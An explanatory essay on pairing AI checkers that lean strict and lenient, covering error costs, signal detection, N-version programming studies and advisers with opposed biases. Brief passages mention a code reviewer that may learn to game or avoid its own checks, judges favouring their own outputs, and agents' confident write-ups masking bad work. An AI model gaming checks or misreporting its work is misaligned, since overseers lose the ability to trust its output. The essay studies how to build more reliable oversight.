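# Pairing AI systems with opposite error tendencies to check one another

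## Two kinds of error and the ways to combine two checkers

Companies and researchers increasingly use one AI system to check the work of another. The checker may review computer code, screen content for a website or audit a compliance report before anyone relies on it. The main reason is that AI systems produce work far faster than people can check it, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who trained an automated code reviewer at OpenAI, add in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that writing a correct change to a program often takes a wide search, while showing that a proposed change is wrong may take only a few well-aimed checks.

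Checkers also make mistakes, and a checker can lean one way, passing too much or rejecting too much. One remedy is to pair two checkers that lean in opposite directions, in the hope that each makes up for the other's weakness. Whether that works depends on what is opposite about them and how their verdicts are combined into one decision.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out a task on their own) that do the work of junior investment bankers. An agent receives a task description, company files and access to market data, and produces documents such as a spreadsheet financial model and a set of slides. A checker then marks each of the task's criteria, typically about a hundred, as "met" or "unmet". Two practising bankers mark the same criteria by hand, and a senior reviewer settles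 their disagreements. The study treats the resulting marks as correct.

Suppose that two AI models, one strict and one lenient, check an agent's submission. One criterion requires the company's valuation to follow from the growth assumptions elsewhere in the workbook. The valuation is right, but the agent typed it in instead of linking it by formula, so it will not update when the assumptions change. The strict model correctly marks the criterion unmet, but the lenient model marks it met. Another criterion requires the agent to give the reasons for an acquisition. The agent gave them but scattered them over two slides, which a banker would accept. This time the lenient model is right to pass the work, and the strict model fails it.

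The lenient model's mistake over the valuation is a *false accept*, which means the checker passes bad work. The strict model's mistake over the acquisition is a *false reject*, which means the checker fails good work. The false-accept rate is the share of bad items that a checker passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of good items that it fails. The glossary of *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines these rates this way for AI judges that mark short answers against a checklist.

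"Leniency" has no settled meaning. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, it is the average number of checklist points by which a judge's total exceeds the correct total. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, define it as the share of a judge's errors that are false accepts, which can mislead anyone who reads it as the rate at which the judge accepts bad work. On a thousand items, a judge that makes three errors, all false accepts, has a leniency of 100 per cent by that measure, while a judge that makes 200 errors, 120 of them false accepts, has a leniency of only 60 per cent but accepts forty times as much bad work.

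### What each error costs

In code review, a false reject is a comment that reports a bug where there is none. A programmer has to stop and look into it, and programmers soon bypass a tool that interrupts them for nothing. OpenAI therefore chose to let its reviewer miss somewhat more in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as a sum:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

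In a hypothetical case, a true finding saves an hour, looking into any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing another ten. A comment is then worth making if it has at least about a 29 per cent chance of being right. If a true finding saves ten hours instead, the break-even point falls to about 3 per cent.

Medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, has the opposite priority. A checker that passes the advice "see a doctor this week" for a patient who is going into respiratory failure has made a false accept, which clinicians call undertriage. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, describe the risks as asymmetric because undertriage can delay or rule out life-saving treatment, while overtriage mainly adds to the use of health services. Overtriage also draws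 staff away from sicker patients and worsens crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes, as *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes. For trauma care, the American College of Surgeons' Committee on Trauma recommends an undertriage rate of at most 5 per cent and suggests that overtriage of up to 35 per cent may be acceptable, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*.

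Which error is worse can depend on how the checker's verdicts are used, even when the work under review stays the same. If developers use the verdicts as rewards in training, a false accept teaches the model to produce more bad work of that kind. Dücker and colleagues observe that a false reject may slow learning but doesn't reward failure. OpenAI accordingly tolerates over-sensitive checks while it trains its code-writing models, but would rather the reviewer it ships to programmers miss some problems than raise false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single checker used for both jobs risks failing at both.

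Chen and colleagues frame the general choice as a calculation that adds the harm of a missed error times the miss rate to the harm of a false alarm times the false-alarm rate. When good and bad work are not equally common, the miss rate also needs weighting by the share of bad work, and the false-alarm rate by the share of good work. Equal error rates therefore don't make a checker neutral in any useful sense. Such a checker would be far too lenient for an emergency department.

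### Threshold and discrimination

The trauma ceilings are hard to stay under because any checker with imperfect judgement faces a trade-off. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how well people and instruments distinguish signal from noise, offers a simple model. In this model, a checker scores each piece of work by how good it looks. The scores of bad work form one bell curve, and those of good work form another further to the right. The curves overlap because some bad work looks good and some good work looks bad.

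The *threshold* is a vertical line marking how much evidence of quality the checker requires before it accepts work. The checker accepts everything to the right of the line, so bad work there becomes false accepts, and good work to the left becomes false rejects. Moving the line to the right makes the checker stricter, which reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. *Discrimination* is the distance between the humps, which measures how well the checker tells good work from bad wherever the line is. Statisticians write it as d′ ("d-prime") and measure it in standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of a hump.

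The following figures come from the mathematics of two equal bell curves and describe no actual model.

| Checker | Distance between humps (d′) | Position of threshold | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | half a unit left of the midpoint | 31% | 7% |
| Balanced | 2 | midpoint | 16% | 16% |
| Strict | 2 | half a unit right of the midpoint | 7% | 31% |
| More discriminating | 3 | midpoint | 7% | 7% |

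The lenient, balanced and strict checkers have the same ability and differ only in where they draw the line between accepting and rejecting. The more discriminating checker makes as few false accepts as the strict one and as few false rejects as the lenient one. At a d′ of 2, moving the line could not achieve both.

Chen and colleagues argue that poor discrimination requires a more capable checker, while a misplaced threshold requires only recalibration. Recalibrating can be as easy as rewriting the instructions. Trębacz and colleagues, for example, steer the same reviewer with guidelines that range from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing "as many findings as possible".

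### Three meanings of "opposite"

Two checkers may look at the same evidence and rank the work in the same order but use different thresholds. The lenient checker then accepts everything the strict one accepts. Requiring both to accept gives the strict checker's verdicts, and requiring at least one to accept gives the lenient checker's. The pair also identifies borderline work, which only the lenient checker accepts, but a single checker that reports its score could do the same with two thresholds. Real checkers never rank work identically, but the closer they come to it, the less the pair improves on one checker with a well-placed threshold.

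Checkers can also have different *blind spots*, meaning they get different cases wrong. Dücker and colleagues describe two checkers that see different evidence by design. AutoRubric reads the log of what the agent did but cannot open the finished files, while Archipelago works from text extracted from the files the agent changed. The log may not show that two labels on a chart overlap, and the extracted text may not show whether an email was sent. Two such checkers could have the same false-accept rate, so that neither is stricter, and still be worth pairing, because one may catch bad work that the other accepts. How much the errors of current AI systems overlap has to be measured.

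A checker built from the same model as the system it checks can share that system's blind spots. Both copies learned from the same text and went through the same later training, so the misconception that led the agent into an error can also lead the checker to overlook it. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher, may make this worse. Chen and colleagues list it among the biases that earlier researchers have described. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to game or avoid its own checks. Telling such a reviewer to be stricter will produce more objections, but there is no particular reason to expect them to include the one it missed.

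Finally, a designer can create opposition by *assigning opposed goals*. The designer instructs one model to build the best case for accepting the work and another to build the best case against it, regardless of what either would have concluded on its own. The two may be copies of a single model, with the same threshold and the same blind spots. Counting their positions as votes makes no sense, because the designer assigned those positions in advance. The useful information is whether the critic finds a specific fault and whether the advocate can answer it.

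"Permissive" and "strict" both describe a checker's threshold. "Credulous" and "sceptical" can describe two different kinds of error, although they sound like opposite ends of the same scale. Chen and colleagues make this distinction when they set out how a checker might respond to an agent's account of its own diligence. They treat gullibility as a loss of discrimination, because a polished account makes bad work harder to tell from good. They treat over-scepticism as a shift of threshold, in which the checker demands more before it accepts and may take "not proven" to mean "wrong". On this view, a credulous checker has a blind spot for bad work with a confident write-up, and moving its threshold will not remove that blind spot.

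"Optimistic" and "pessimistic" usually describe estimates, such as the probability that a program will run or the number of weeks a project will take. The usual measure is *signed bias*, the average of the estimate minus the truth. For a yes-or-no verdict, consistent optimism has the same effect as leniency, because adding a point to every score is equivalent to lowering the passing threshold by a point. These words can also describe assigned roles, and telling a model to act as a sceptical reviewer may raise its threshold or only change its tone.

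### Rules for combining two verdicts

*Accept only if both accept* reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, because all work, good or bad, has to pass two checkers. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) analyses this rule as a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at both levels of an organisation. For larger panels, *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less strict version called a minority veto, which rejects work if a set number of judges object, even when most would pass it.

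*Accept if either accepts* guards against false rejects by giving good work a second chance, but it gives bad work one too. Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation that uses this rule a polyarchy. Under the hierarchy's rule, the second checker only needs to see what the first one accepted, while under the polyarchy's rule it only needs to see what the first one rejected. This difference matters when most work is good and checking is expensive.

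Both rules treat unanimous verdicts alike, so the choice between them matters only when the checkers disagree. Sah and Stiglitz reason that an organisation should accept split cases if they are worth having on average and reject them otherwise. That depends on how common bad projects are and how much a bad one loses compared with what a good one gains. They assume that both reviewers have the same error rates. If one checker is strict and the other lenient, it also matters which one accepts, because the strict checker's acceptance is stronger evidence of quality.

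*Averaging the scores* reduces the error of whichever checker leans more strongly. Suppose a report deserves a 6. If the strict checker gives it a 4 and the lenient checker an 8, the average is right. If the lenient checker gives it a 10, the average is 7, which is still too lenient. The errors cancel exactly only when the leans are equal in size, and anyone who has measured the leans could correct a single checker by subtracting its lean. The average over many items can be correct even when the individual scores are wrong. Vaugrante and Hagendorff therefore report the average size of a judge's errors alongside its signed bias, in which errors above and below the truth cancel. Averaging also needs graded scores, because a yes and a no average to a half, which doesn't settle the verdict.

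*Escalating on disagreement* means sending split cases to a person or a more resource-intensive check. It guards against both errors, provided that the two checkers disagree and the person gets it right. Bad work that both checkers pass goes through without escalation, and good work that both reject stays rejected. Shared blind spots therefore matter a great deal, because two checkers that miss the same flaw will not disagree about it. The rule also uses the human attention that automated checking was meant to save. Chen and colleagues warn that an over-suspicious checker sends correct work back to the people whose workload it should reduce. A pair with widely separated thresholds would do this constantly.

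*Letting the two argue before a judge*, either a person or another AI system, suits checkers with opposed goals. Argument can guard against a false accept when the critic points out a flaw the judge would have missed, and against a false reject when the advocate shows that an apparent flaw is harmless. Unlike the other rules, it can reveal new evidence, and it makes the critic argue against work that both models would have passed if asked separately. The outcome still depends partly on the judge's own threshold and discrimination. In the banking example, if the critic points to the typed-in valuation, the judge can open the workbook and check, but a judge who cannot open it has to choose between two confident accounts.

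## What probability says about pairing a strict and a lenient checker

The less often a strict and a lenient checker are wrong about the same piece of work, the better they work as a pair. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 900 of them good and 100 bad. Alone, the strict checker passes 5 per cent of the bad outputs (5) and fails 30 per cent of the good ones (270), while the lenient checker passes 30 per cent of the bad outputs (30) and fails 5 per cent of the good ones (45). These invented rates stay the same in what follows, and only the overlap between the two checkers' errors changes.

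### One pair, three patterns of error

If the errors are *independent*, one checker's mistake on a bad output doesn't change the chance that the other also gets it wrong, and the same holds for good outputs. The chance that both pass a bad output is then 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 per cent, an average of 1.5 of the 100 bad outputs. The chance that both reject a good output is also 1.5 per cent, an average of 13.5 of the 900.

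Requiring both checkers to pass an output therefore lets through only 1.5 bad outputs, but it fails 301.5 good ones. Requiring at least one to pass it lets through 33.5 bad outputs and fails 13.5 good ones. If a person reviews every disagreement, they see 320 outputs, 288 good and 32 bad. If they judge all of them correctly, the only errors left are the 1.5 bad outputs that both checkers passed and the 13.5 good ones that both failed.

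Now suppose that the checkers differ only in threshold, so the 30 bad outputs that the lenient checker passes include the 5 that the strict checker passes. "Both must accept" then gives the same results as the strict checker alone, with twice as many checks, because the lenient checker accepts everything the strict one accepts. Escalation sends 250 outputs to a person, passes 5 bad ones and fails 45 good ones.

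At the other extreme, the errors never coincide. Escalation then sends 350 outputs to a person and leaves no errors at all.

| Rule | Independent errors | Differ only in threshold | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must accept | 1.5 bad passed, 301.5 good failed | 5 bad passed, 270 good failed | 0 bad passed, 315 good failed |
| Either may accept | 33.5 bad passed, 13.5 good failed | 30 bad passed, 45 good failed | 35 bad passed, 0 good failed |
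| Escalate on disagreement | 1.5 bad passed, 13.5 good failed, 320 to a person | 5 bad passed, 45 good failed, 250 to a person | 0 bad passed, 0 good failed, 350 to a person |

A case goes to the person when exactly one checker is wrong. The strict checker makes 275 errors and the lenient one 75, so there would be 350 escalations if they never erred on the same case. Each shared error reduces that number by two and lets one wrong verdict through. The pair that differs only in threshold shares 35 more errors than the independent pair, so it sends the person 70 fewer cases but lets through 35 more wrong verdicts. A low rate of disagreement can mean either that both checkers are good or that they are wrong on the same cases.

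The person's work accounts for much of the improvement, so the pair should be compared with a single checker that gets the same help. In the bell-curve model of signal detection theory, both checkers have a discrimination (d′) of about 2.17. A single checker like this, with two thresholds set to send the 320 most doubtful outputs to a person, would pass about 3.6 bad outputs and fail about 32 good ones. Adding the second, independent checker reduces these errors to 1.5 and 13.5 for the same human effort.

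A split verdict also doesn't help the person tell which checker is right. With these rates, an acceptance from the strict checker multiplies the odds that the work is good by 14, and a rejection from the lenient checker divides them by 14. The escalated outputs include nine good ones for every bad one, the same ratio as in the original thousand. If no person were available to settle the split cases, accepting them would be worthwhile only if a bad output did less than nine times as much harm as a good one did good.

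The same model can also supply the scores needed for averaging. If the checkers differ only in threshold, averaging their scores is equivalent to using one threshold halfway between theirs. That threshold passes about 14 bad outputs and fails about 125 good ones. If the random parts of their scores are independent, averaging also raises the discrimination to about 3.07, so only about 6 bad outputs pass and about 56 good ones fail, with no person involved.

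Real pairs lie between these patterns, and researchers describe the overlap with measures such as the all-wrong rate and the effective number of votes.

### Estimates on opposite sides of the truth

When checkers estimate a quantity, a strict checker gives a more pessimistic estimate than a lenient one. Their opposite tendencies help if one estimate is too high and the other too low, which Larrick and Soll (2006) call *bracketing* in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*.

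Suppose a project will take 10 weeks. The optimist estimates 7 and the pessimist 15, so their errors are 3 and 5 weeks, and picking one estimate at random would give an average error of 4 weeks. The average of the two estimates is 11, which is off by only 1. If the estimates had been 12 and 16, the errors would have been 2 and 6, again 4 on average. The averaged estimate of 14 would also have been off by 4, so averaging would have been no better or worse than picking one at random.

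Measured by the size of the error, an averaged estimate does at least as well as the average judge, and it does better if the two judges ever bracket the truth, with one too high and the other too low. In experiments, Larrick and Soll found that people often believe averaging does no better than the average judge. But averaging can still do worse than the better judge. If the truth is 10, estimates of 9 and 15 average to 12, which is further off than the 9.

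Two judges are more likely to bracket the truth, with one estimate above it and one below, if they lean in opposite directions. Unbiased judges with independent random errors bracket it half the time. If one leans low and the other high, each by one standard deviation of its random error, and the errors follow a bell curve, they bracket it 73 per cent of the time. If both lean the same way by that amount, the figure falls to 27 per cent. Minson et al. (2011), drawing on work by Soll and Larrick, report that averaging helps substantially more when a pair brackets the answer.

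Yaniv et al. (2012) treat an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. From this description, the expected squared error of two averaged estimates splits into three parts:

(average bias)² + ½ × (average variance) + ½ × (covariance)

The variance measures how widely each judge's random errors scatter, and the covariance measures how far the two judges' random errors rise and fall together. Averaging halves the contribution of the variance for any pair of judges. Opposite leans reduce only the first term, and the covariance depends on whether the judges make errors on the same cases.

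In the next table, the optimist's estimates are 3 weeks too short on average and the pessimist's are 3 weeks too long. Each has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 weeks (a variance of 4). The typical error is the square root of the total.

| Estimate | Bias term | Variance term | Covariance term | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist alone | 9 | 4 | none | 13 | 3.6 weeks |
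| Two optimists, independent random errors | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 3.3 weeks |
| Optimist and pessimist, independent random errors | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 weeks |
| Optimist and pessimist, identical random errors | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 weeks |
| Optimist alone, with 3 weeks added | 0 | 4 | none | 4 | 2.0 weeks |
| Two optimists, with 3 weeks added, independent random errors | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 weeks |

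### The case for subtracting the bias instead

The last rows of the table show the main objection to pairing judges with opposite biases, which is that a known bias can be corrected without a second judge. Anyone who knows that the optimist's estimates are 3 weeks short on average can add 3 weeks. The corrected optimist then does as well as an optimist and a pessimist whose random errors are identical, and two corrected optimists with independent errors do as well as an optimist and a pessimist with independent errors. Once the bias is known, a second judge helps only if its random errors differ from the first judge's. The same is true of a yes-or-no checker whose threshold can be moved.

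Measuring a constant bias need not take much data. With the random errors in the example, sixteen finished projects would be enough to estimate it to within about half a week. The reply to the objection therefore depends on the biases being unknown or changing.

Without the true answers, designers can't measure a bias and subtract it, or confirm that two opposite biases are equal in size. This weakens the case for pairing when the bias is unknown. A designer can give the optimist and the pessimist mirror-image instructions, but their errors may not match. If the optimist's estimate is 1 week too short and the pessimist's is 5 weeks too long, the average is 2 weeks too long, which is worse than the optimist's estimate alone.

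The case for pairing is stronger when biases change. Suppose someone has measured the optimist's bias and corrected for it, and then a new kind of project comes in on which the optimist is 5 weeks short instead of 3. The corrected estimate is now 2 weeks short. If the pessimist's bias also grows, from 3 weeks over to 5, the average of the two uncorrected estimates is still right. Even if the pessimist's bias doesn't change, the average is only 1 week short, and the gap between the estimates widens from 6 weeks to 8. Whoever monitors the pair can see the wider gap before any project has finished, but someone with a single estimate would have no such warning.

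But the change may push both estimates in the same direction. If the optimist is now 5 weeks short and the pessimist only 1 week over, the average is 2 weeks short, the same error as the corrected optimist. The gap between them is still 6 weeks, so it doesn't reveal the change. A partner protects against changes that drive the two estimates apart, but two copies of one model seem especially exposed to changes that shift both the same way.

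Subtracting the average bias also fails when the bias depends on the case. An optimistic estimator might be right about small projects and underestimate large ones by 6 weeks. If the two kinds are equally common, it underestimates by 3 weeks on average, and adding 3 weeks to everything makes every estimate wrong. A useful partner for this estimator would be accurate about large projects, whatever its overall bias.

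### Why separate work does not give independent errors

Software engineers studied errors that cluster on particular cases long before anyone used AI systems as checkers. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the finished system compares the programs' outputs or takes a vote. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in a thousand uses would both fail on the same use once in a million. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) sets out two mathematical models that explain why engineers cannot count on independence.

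Eckhardt and Lee published the first model in 1985. It gives every input x a *difficulty*, θ(x), which is the chance that a program fails on x if a randomly chosen team wrote it. Two teams that work entirely separately both fail on that input with a chance of θ(x) × θ(x), so for any one input their failures are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next. The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² across all inputs, and the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance. Therefore:

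P(both fail) = (average failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

Suppose that half of all inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while each program independently fails on 20 per cent of the hard half. Each program's overall failure rate is 10 per cent, so if failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would both fail on 1 per cent of them. Instead, both fail on 4 per cent of the hard inputs, which is 2 per cent of the total. The extra percentage point is the variance in failure probability across inputs. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 20 per cent chance of failing too, rather than 10.

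The effect can be far larger when only a small share of inputs cause failures. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99 per cent of inputs cause no trouble and the rest vary in difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 3 inputs in 100,000, but in this example they fail together on 370 in 100,000.

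Checkers fit the same model if a "failure" is a wrong verdict and an "input" is a piece of work. The engineers' formula covers systems that fail only when both programs fail. A system that escalates disagreements to a reliable person meets this condition. A system that requires both checkers to accept meets it only for bad work. Two checkers can run in isolation and still pass the same bad work because some bad work is harder to spot.

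### Methods with different weaknesses

The second model allows for teams that work in deliberately different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that such pairs can in theory do better than independence. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the variance gives way to a covariance:

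P(both fail) = failure rate of A × failure rate of B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance between two methods' failure rates can be negative, unlike the variance of one method's rate. Suppose there are two equally common types of case. Method A fails on 20 per cent of the first type and never on the second, while method B does the reverse, so each fails on 10 per cent of cases overall. Two programs written with method A fail together on 2 per cent of all cases, as do two written with method B. The product of the overall failure rates is 0.01, but a program written with A and one written with B never fail together, so the covariance is −0.01. They never fail together because at least one of the methods is perfect on each case. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) points out that joint failures fall to zero only when cases divide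 in this way.

The same formula describes the strict and the lenient checker. Suppose half of the 100 bad outputs contain crude flaws and half contain well-disguised ones. The strict checker passes none of the crude flaws and 10 per cent of the disguised ones, which is still 5 per cent overall. If the lenient checker passes 10 per cent of the crude flaws and 50 per cent of the disguised ones, its overall rate is still 30 per cent, and 2.5 bad outputs get past both checkers. If it passes 50 per cent of the crude flaws and 10 per cent of the disguised ones, its overall rate is the same, but only 0.5 get past both. One model with two sets of instructions would presumably resemble the first case.

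A mixed pair can be worth having even if the covariance is positive. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, showed that a mixed pair fails together less often on average than two of either kind, provided that the two matched pairs are equally reliable. If they aren't, a mixed pair can do worse even when the covariance is negative. For example, if method B's failure rates were (0.3, 0.9), it would do worst where method A does best, but it would be so unreliable that a mixed pair would fail together on 3 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for two programs written with method A.

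Mixing methods is even riskier under majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues note that it can make a two-out-of-three vote worse. For example, if three rare kinds of case each make up 1 per cent of the total, and three methods each fail on a different pair of them, then each method alone fails on 2 per cent of cases. But on each of the three kinds, two methods fail and outvote the third, so the panel fails on 3 per cent.

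Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) found negative covariance in a study of people checking software, *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They used results from an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway-signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code, and 36 tested what the program did. The researchers calculated how many faults different pairs would miss from the share of students who missed each fault.

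| Pair | First program: faults missed | Second program: faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On the second program, the mixed pair did better than independence would predict. On the first, the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still did better than both matched pairs. As in the example with (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), each method missed more than the other on one kind of fault, though the contrast was much weaker. Code readers missed 70 per cent of the faults that involved labels for train routes, while testers missed 29 per cent. Of the other faults, readers missed 33 per cent and testers missed 55 per cent.

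Sixteen faults are too few to support a general rule, and the figures cover only missed faults, not false alarms. Still, one group looked at the code and the other at its behaviour, so they differed in their blind spots. Nobody had asked either group to be stricter than the other.

### Tests of the independence assumption

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of N-version programming. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the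 testing would not filter out shared faults.

Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

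About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so local teaching does not explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes individual mistakes more readily than shared misconceptions.

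Supporters of N-version programming objected to the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. Littlewood and colleagues report that when the two researchers formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, so the experiment does not show that redundancy is useless. Some groups, however, were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

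In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of the students. They combined five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the same specification. Forty-eight passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

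Changing the agent or the language did not remove the overlap in failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

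Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which had failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting protected the system from errors peculiar to one program but did little about errors that many programs shared. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, barely fewer than the 429 failures of a single program at the 95th percentile.

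In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) applied the two mathematical models to much larger collections of programs, written by 14 AI models in four languages. They too found that pairs can be more reliable than single programs. The gain depends on the task, the language and the settings used to generate the code, and correlated failures remained a problem.

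### Why useful differences are hard to design

Engineers call it *forced diversity* when a project manager makes teams use different methods in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The manager needs to know in advance which cases each method handles badly. Littlewood and colleagues observe that this knowledge is usually missing, and that where it exists, it tends to concern the mistakes people make, not how often those mistakes cause failures in use. The manager also has to weigh the benefit of a different method against the risk that it is simply worse. Even two languages and two ways of testing give four combinations, and nobody can work out how much the combinations differ by looking at the languages and the tests separately.

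Separate teams are less independent when the same influences reach both, such as similar schooling, the same reference books and clarifications of the specification that go to everyone, which Salako and Strigini mention. Isolating the teams also has drawbacks, because a shared clarification may spread a mistaken view of the problem but can also correct an error that would have affected both programs. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Airbus used separately written software in its A320, A330 and A340.

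Ron and colleagues list shared training text and overlapping model families among the likely sources of errors that AI systems share. Giving one checker a strict prompt and the other a lenient prompt changes neither. Choosing models by how differently they behave looks more promising than assuming that they differ, since *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found, across 38 models, that similarity in how models produce their outputs predicts shared failures. Choosing this way still requires test cases with known answers, preferably sorted by type, as the railway data were. The same test cases would show how strict or lenient each checker is overall, and therefore how to correct a checker used alone.

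## What economic theory says about advisers with opposed interests

The probability models treat a checker's errors as fixed, so adding a second checker never changes the first one's verdicts. Economists study advisers who choose what to report and may change their reports if they know a rival will also speak. Some of their results strongly favour pairing advisers with opposite biases, but a "bias" in these models is a preference for a particular outcome, not a tendency to make mistakes.

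### Why a biased adviser blurs the truth

The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In this model, an adviser knows the exact state of the world. A decision maker wants to choose the action that matches that state, but the adviser prefers a somewhat higher or lower one. Economists call the adviser's report *cheap talk* because making it doesn't itself reduce the adviser's payoff and the decision maker can't verify it.

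Suppose the state is the quality of a piece of work, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The decision maker wants the score to equal the quality, but a lenient adviser wants it to be 2.5 points higher. If the decision maker believed every exact report, the adviser would add 2.5 points. If the decision maker then subtracted 2.5, the adviser would add more. Exact reports therefore can't be part of an *equilibrium*, in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour.

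An adviser who wants a score above the true quality can still report truthfully if the reports are vague. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) gives an example on a scale from 0 to 1, converted here to 0 to 100, in which the adviser wants a score 2.5 points above the true quality. At best, the adviser reports which of four ranges the quality falls in: 0–10, 10–30, 30–60 or 60–100. The decision maker then gives the midpoint of that range as the score. When the true quality is exactly 30, the adviser wants 32.5, which is equally far from the midpoints 20 and 45, so the adviser has no reason to name the wrong range.

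Each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, so a larger bias leaves room for fewer ranges. With a bias of 11.1 points there are only two ranges, 0–28 and 28–100. With a bias of 25 points or more there is only one range, so the decision maker learns nothing.

### Two advisers who lean the same way

Krishna and Morgan then add another adviser, who also knows the true state. The two advisers speak in public, one after the other. If both want the score to be too high, the decision maker never does better by consulting both than by consulting only the less biased one. The next table gives the typical error for advisers with biases of 2.5 and 11.1 points.

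| Advice | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9 points |
| More biased adviser alone | 18.2 points |
| Less biased adviser alone | 9.1 points |
| Both, neither aware of the other | 9.0 points |
| Both, aware of each other, with the decision maker relying on both | 15.7 points |

The last row shows the best result the decision maker can get while both advisers' reports still affect the decision. The less biased adviser can now count on the other to support an exaggeration, so fine distinctions are no longer credible. The boundaries between the ranges fall from 10, 30 and 60 to about 1, 13 and 34, which leaves everything from 34 to 100 in a single range. Krishna and Morgan sum this up as "Bad advice drives out good advice". The decision maker can avoid the damage by ignoring the more biased adviser.

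The damage comes from the advisers knowing about each other. Someone who consults two AI systems separately, without telling either about the other, should avoid it, although in this example the gain from the extra adviser is tiny.

### Two advisers who lean opposite ways

If one adviser wants a score that is too high and the other wants one that is too low, the decision maker can use each to deter the other from misreporting. Suppose the true quality is 50. The strict adviser speaks first, followed by the lenient adviser, who wants a score 10 points too high, or 60. The decision maker adopts the strict adviser's score unless the lenient adviser's is at least 20 points higher, and then adopts the lenient adviser's.

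| Strict adviser reports | Lenient adviser's best reply | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (the truth) | Agree, because 50 and 70 are equally far from 60 | 50 |
| 45 | Object with 65, which is closer to 60 than 45 is | 65 |
| 30 | Object with 60 | 60 |

Understating the quality would lead to a higher score than telling the truth, which the strict adviser doesn't want, so it tells the truth. This holds however large its bias is. The arrangement works for any quality below 80. Above that, an objection would need a score of more than 100, so the decision maker learns only that the quality is between 80 and 100. Even so, the typical error is 2.6 points, compared with 17.6 for the lenient adviser alone.

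An adviser who is useless alone can become useful when paired with one who has the opposite bias. A lenient adviser with a bias of 40 points reveals nothing alone, but as the second speaker in such a pair would help reveal the exact quality whenever it is below 20.

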